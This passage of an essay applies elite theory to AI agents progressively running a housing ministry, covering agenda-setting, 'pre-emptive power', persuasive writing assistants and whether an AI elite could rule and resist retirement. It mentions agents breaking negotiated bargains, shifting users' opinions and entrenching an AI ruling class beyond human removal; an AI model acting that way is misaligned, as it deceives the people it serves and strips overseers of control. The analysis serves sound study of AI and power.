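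Losing could also become more dangerous. Before step 3, a new government that wanted to use the housing ministry against its opponents would have had to win over 200 managers, many of whom would have outlasted it. After step 3, it could change the agents' instructions in an afternoon. The theory still applies at this stage because it explains why the parties would find it harder to trust each other. Agents could help restore some of that trust. As advisers, they could draft the terms of a settlement and report any breach within the hour. The parties could also agree that nobody may change the ministry's agents without the consent of both.

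The explanation changes when agents make the bargain themselves. At step 4, an agent's promise is no more reliable than the minister's, because he can order the agent to break it. At step 5, the agents would have to trust one another. Poland's leaders knew what martial law had been like and could lose their own freedom, but an agent has neither reason for restraint unless somebody builds it in. The agents that traded votes in Seyedin and colleagues' game kept few of their bargains. More capable agents might do better, perhaps because they could inspect one another's records or because copies of one model could predict what the others would do. The result would be a kind of settlement, but Higley and Pakulski's account of how leaders come to trust each other would not explain it.

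### Agendas and preferences that nobody set out to change

These theories mostly look for rulers among people who hold posts and make decisions. Two later accounts of power depend less on visible decisions. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied to Dahl that power has a second face. Besides winning disputes, powerful groups can keep awkward questions off the agenda. In 1974 the sociologist Steven Lukes added a third face, the ability to shape what people want so that they never think of objecting.

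Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against the smoke in 1949. Gary, which depended on U.S. Steel alone, did nothing until 1962. The company hardly had to lobby, because people in Gary expected it to object and so didn't raise the issue. An organisation can therefore affect an agenda without doing much, and perhaps without thinking much about it.

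Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that AI now shapes agendas and preferences before anyone makes a conscious choice. It affects which patients look high-risk on a doctor's screen, which cases reach the top of an investigator's queue and which stories people see. They explicitly make no claim that the systems are sentient. They propose a fourth face of power, pre-emptive power, in which a system forecasts what is likely to happen and acts in advance. In their view, the older accounts all assumed that human institutions created the setting for decisions and changed it at a human pace.

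The housing ministry could run into this at step 1. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests a week, half from builders and half from tenants, and the minister has time to read ten. In the past, ministers approved 60 per cent of builders' requests and 40 per cent of tenants'. Someone tells an agent to forward the ten requests the minister is most likely to approve. If the agent knows only whether a builder or a tenant sent each request, it will forward ten from builders. A moderate difference in approval rates then excludes tenants completely, although nobody wanted to silence them. A year later, the agent's records will contain no recent approvals for tenants, which will seem to justify leaving them out.

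Some evidence suggests that preferences can shift in a similar way. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media was good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that favoured one side, and in a survey afterwards their opinions leaned the same way. The researchers had chosen the assistant's slant, but an ordinary model could acquire one from its training text without anyone intending it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of a single persuasive conversation mostly fades within months, but an assistant that someone uses every day could keep renewing it.

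Pre-emptive power is less clearly a new face of power. Leaving the tenants' requests unread is agenda control as Bachrach and Baratz described it, and insurers and police forces acted on forecasts long before they had AI. Tumin and Edelmann wrote their paper to start a discussion, and it contains no measurements that would show a difference in kind. AI does make the old process faster, and it can apply one ranking rule in thousands of offices at once, whereas a biased clerk would have affected only the requests he handled.

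It is also debatable whether an effect nobody intended counts as power. Mills and Dahl both defined power in terms of what someone wants, and the agent in the ministry doesn't want builders to win. Lukes thought people could exercise power without intending the result, but he was still thinking of people or groups. Tumin and Edelmann partly settle the question when they write that such systems always reflect earlier choices about design and control. They advise asking who set a system's objective, chose its data and decided when it should act.

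In the ministry, that leads to whoever wrote the instruction about likely approvals. At first this person has made a mistake with political consequences, which is different from ruling. But if the builders' association finds out how the ranking works and lobbies to keep it, the association is exercising power over the agenda in the ordinary sense. An accidental bias can therefore become a tool of an elite without any change to the software.

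The ministry could check for such a bias by sending the minister a few randomly chosen requests each week, whatever their rank, and comparing how often he approved them. Effects on preferences are harder to check because a researcher has to know what people would have wanted otherwise, an old difficulty with Lukes's theory. This is partly easier with AI than with influences like childhood, which a government can't assign at random. It could randomly assign different models to similar offices and see whether their staff came to want different things.

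### Positions or people

Elite theory already applies to some unusual rulers. From 1250 to 1517, Egypt's ruling class consisted largely of mamluks, soldiers whom earlier members of the class had bought abroad as enslaved boys. Their sons generally couldn't succeed them in the ranks, so the class replaced its members by buying more boys. Mosca thought that all ruling classes tend to become hereditary, but a historian can drop that claim and still use the rest of his theory to describe who governed Egypt and how they kept control.

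People who think elite theory would survive AI can argue that it is about positions from which a few can direct many. Priests, landowners, party secretaries and company directors have all held such positions, and the theory outlasted each change. If AI agents came to hold them, Mosca's organised minority, Mills's command posts and the technical half of Michels's law would still apply. Dahl's test would also work, because it identifies who prevailed, whether human or AI.

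The opposing argument is that a list of positions explains very little unless we also know what their holders want, how long they last and why others obey them. The mamluks wanted money and rank and feared being murdered, and historians explain their plots by these motives. Knowing that an AI agent holds a minister's post explains much less than knowing that a mamluk held one, because developers can train agents to pursue very different goals.

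Human rulers also die. Spain began its move to democracy after Francisco Franco, who had governed for 36 years, died in 1975. There would be no such opening under an AI elite unless someone had the power to retire it.

Mosca's account of legitimacy also depends on human agency. He observed that ruling classes can fall when new beliefs upset the habits of mind on which popular obedience rests. An AI elite that still needed human cooperation would therefore need a political formula, probably that machines are impartial and can't take bribes, which is how Rama presented Diella to Albanians. An elite that could enforce its decisions with machines alone wouldn't need such a formula.

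The case for elite theory's survival is sound, but it shows only that researchers could still find out who ruled. Mosca and Pareto were mainly trying to explain why ruling classes rise and fall, and Higley and Pakulski why some of them restrain themselves. These explanations depend most on human beings, and someone studying an AI elite would have to replace them with facts about training, ownership and access to computers.

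That replacement becomes necessary only when agents make the final decisions. As long as a person can overrule them, the human explanations apply to that person more strongly than before. When the housing ministry had 2,211 officials, directors could restrain a lazy or vindictive minister, and managers could quietly ignore his worst orders. At step 4, his temperament, fears and health would affect every tenant in the country. If he fell ill, no deputy would know the work well enough to take charge, and anyone with access to the agents' instructions could run the ministry in his name.
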